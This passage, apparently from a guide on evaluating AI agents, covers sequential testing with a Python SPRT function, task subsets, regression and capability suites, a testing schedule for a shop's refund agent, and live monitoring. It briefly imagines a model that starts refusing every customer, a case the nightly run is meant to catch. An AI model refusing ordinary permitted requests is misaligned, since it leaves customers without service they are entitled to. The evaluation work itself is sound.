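A fixed number of runs wastes money when the result is clear early. If the agent fails the first five of 100 runs, there is little point in finishing the other 95. But a developer can't calculate an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run and stop at the first good result, because each extra check raises the chance of stopping on a result that is due to luck.

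A sequential test allows for this. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a system for testing whether agents have got worse, applies one that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer chooses a good pass rate, such as 90%, and a bad one, such as 80%. Each run then moves a running score up or down, according to how much more likely its result would be at the bad rate than at the good one:

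```python
from math import log

def sequential_test(run_random_task, good=0.90, bad=0.80,
                    alpha=0.05, beta=0.10, limit=200):
    # alpha: accepted chance of failing a version at the good rate
    # beta: accepted chance of passing a version at the bad rate
    score = 0.0
    for n in range(1, limit + 1):
        if run_random_task():                     # the run passed
            score += log(bad / good)              # -0.12
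        else:
            score += log((1 - bad) / (1 - good))  # +0.69
        if score <= log(beta / (1 - alpha)):      # -2.25
            return "PASS", n
        if score >= log((1 - beta) / alpha):      # +2.89
            return "FAIL", n
    return "INCONCLUSIVE", limit
```

The test ends with a pass after twenty passes in a row, or with a fail after five failures in a row. Each failure along the way takes about six more passes to offset. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same error limits. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% version, which doesn't match the paper's own formula.) A version halfway between the two rates takes longest, at about 80 runs on average.

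This test needs fewer runs than a test comparing two versions because it compares one version with a fixed standard. It won't detect a fall from 98% to 92%, since both are above the good rate.

*AgentAssay* allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that don't clearly show a pass or a fail. Suppose the shop requires a pass rate of at least 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. That is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 79%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. Before a release, an agent that passes is deployed, one that fails is blocked, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

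In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing cut the number of runs from 100 to an average of 22. But every agent passed every run, and a sequential test reaches a pass verdict fastest when there are no failures. An agent that failed occasionally would need more runs. The pass rate also never dropped in these experiments, so they don't measure how well the method detects a drop.

*AgentAssay* can also compare patterns in the traces, such as which tools the agent called and how long its output was. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail testing detected none. No pass rate had fallen, so there was no drop for pass-or-fail testing to detect, and the changes may have been harmless. An unusual pattern is therefore a weak reason to block a release, though it is worth reading some traces when one appears.

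All these methods depend on conditions that a team can easily break. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that early stopping may give invalid results if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence which tasks come next. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point can vary each time, and that the team must decide in advance how large a difference matters.

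Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks are needed to reach the full benchmark's conclusion about two agents. The subset had to give few wrong conclusions, cover every group of tasks and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. This required 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, so no single percentage is safe to copy. The shop also needs the coverage rule, because a random fifth of its tasks might contain no case like B, and an agent that refunds everyone would then look excellent.

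A test runner can also stop a single run early, once further steps are unlikely to change the verdict, as *EarlyEval* (2026) does. In case B, it can stop as soon as the agent refunds order 311, because nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run pass.

### Regression suites and capability suites

Anthropic separates tests into two kinds of suite. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken. A capability suite contains tasks the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate starts low and shows whether the agent is improving. Cases A and B belong in the shop's regression suite. A case in which a customer returns three items from two orders, one of them bought with a discount, might belong in the capability suite.

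Mixing the two can hide a serious problem. Suppose the shop has 40 regression tasks and 10 capability tasks, and a new prompt changes the pass rates like this:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 40 regression tasks | 98% | **93%** |
| 10 capability tasks | 30% | 50% |
| All 50 tasks | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The overall score doesn't change, but the agent now fails ordinary customers more than three times as often. The release rule should therefore apply only to the regression suite.

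When the agent handles a capability task reliably, the task can move to the regression suite. The shop then needs harder tasks to replace it, because a suite the agent always passes can't show further improvement. Anthropic reports that the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single attempts at coding problems and missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

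There is no accepted standard for when a suite is large or varied enough. Huo and colleagues report that developers rely on their own judgement, for example by covering known edge cases or grouping similar user requests. The shop can at least check that its tasks cover every tool, every policy rule and each common kind of request, including requests the agent should refuse.

### A schedule for the shop

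The cheapest checks can run all the time, while the expensive ones should wait until a decision depends on them. For the refund agent, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What runs | What happens on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every commit (saved code change) | Mocked tests of the tools and harness | The change doesn't go in |
| Every change to the prompt or a tool, and every night | Cases A and B and a few other real tasks | A developer reads the traces |
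| Before a release or a change of model | 50 regression tasks, three runs each, and the capability suite | A regression failure blocks the release; an unclear result leads to more runs |
| Every live conversation | Code checks on the records and tool calls | The harness stops the action or passes the case to staff |
| A random sample of live conversations | A judge, with a person reviewing some of its verdicts | Staff look for the cause |
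| After a confirmed failure | A new task based on the trace | The task joins one of the suites |

The nightly run is meant to catch changes the shop didn't make, such as an unannounced model update. It is too small to detect a slight decline, but it will usually catch a model that has started refusing everyone.

The price of a run largely determines how many the shop can afford before a release. In Bhardwaj's experiments, 100 runs of short tasks cost $0.13 to $0.34 with the paid models. Bhardwaj also estimates that one complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 150 runs would cost $750 to $2,250. The refund agent has only five tools and short conversations, so its runs should cost closer to the low end. A team with an expensive coding agent has more reason to use sequential tests and to save full runs for releases.

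Live conversations have no reference answer, but code can still check rules that hold for every customer. The agent must verify the customer's identity before it pays a refund, the item must have been returned, the total refunded must not exceed the price, and any refund the agent announces must appear in the records. These checks take almost no compute, so they can run on every conversation instead of a sample.

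Each judge verdict requires a model call and may change if the judge is run again, so judging a sample of conversations is usually enough. A larger sample is more likely to include a rare fault. If 1% of conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The shop may also want to review extra conversations with refusals or complaints, but it should count them separately, since only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common a fault is.

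Live monitoring also catches problems that the test tasks don't cover. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of traces every week and following up on users' complaints. For a major change, the shop can randomly assign customers to the old or new version. This comparison measures real results, but it can take weeks and exposes customers to the agent's mistakes.

### When a check fails on live output

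The harness should first prevent further harm. If the agent hasn't yet made the payment or sent the message, the harness can hold it and pass the case to staff. If the money has already gone, staff have to correct the records and contact the customer.

Asking the agent to rewrite a rejected message is often reasonable, but each attempt gives a bad message another chance to get through. Suppose the agent can't handle a particular request and the check wrongly accepts 10% of bad messages. With up to five independent attempts, the chance that the customer receives a bad message is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). One retry is a sensible limit before a person takes over. The harness should never repeat a refund without first checking whether the earlier one went through.

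Someone then has to find out whether the agent, the check or the policy was at fault. Even a good check raises many false alarms when it runs on every conversation. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good conversations, 10,000 good conversations a week will produce 100 false alarms. The shop should record a new check's verdicts for a while without acting on them before letting it hold up customers.

If the agent was at fault, the developer can search saved traces for the same mistake. The search needs no new agent runs and shows how many other customers the mistake affected. Saved traces can't show whether a new version has fixed the problem, because they record only what the old version did.

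The developer should turn the failure into a task and run it several times on the old version before attempting a fix. If the old version makes the mistake in only 5% of runs, a single pass after the fix is weak evidence that it worked, since the old version would also pass 95% of the time. The developer would need about 60 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is now below 5%. A single-step test uses fewer resources. It starts from the recorded conversation just before the mistake, where the agent may make the mistake more often.
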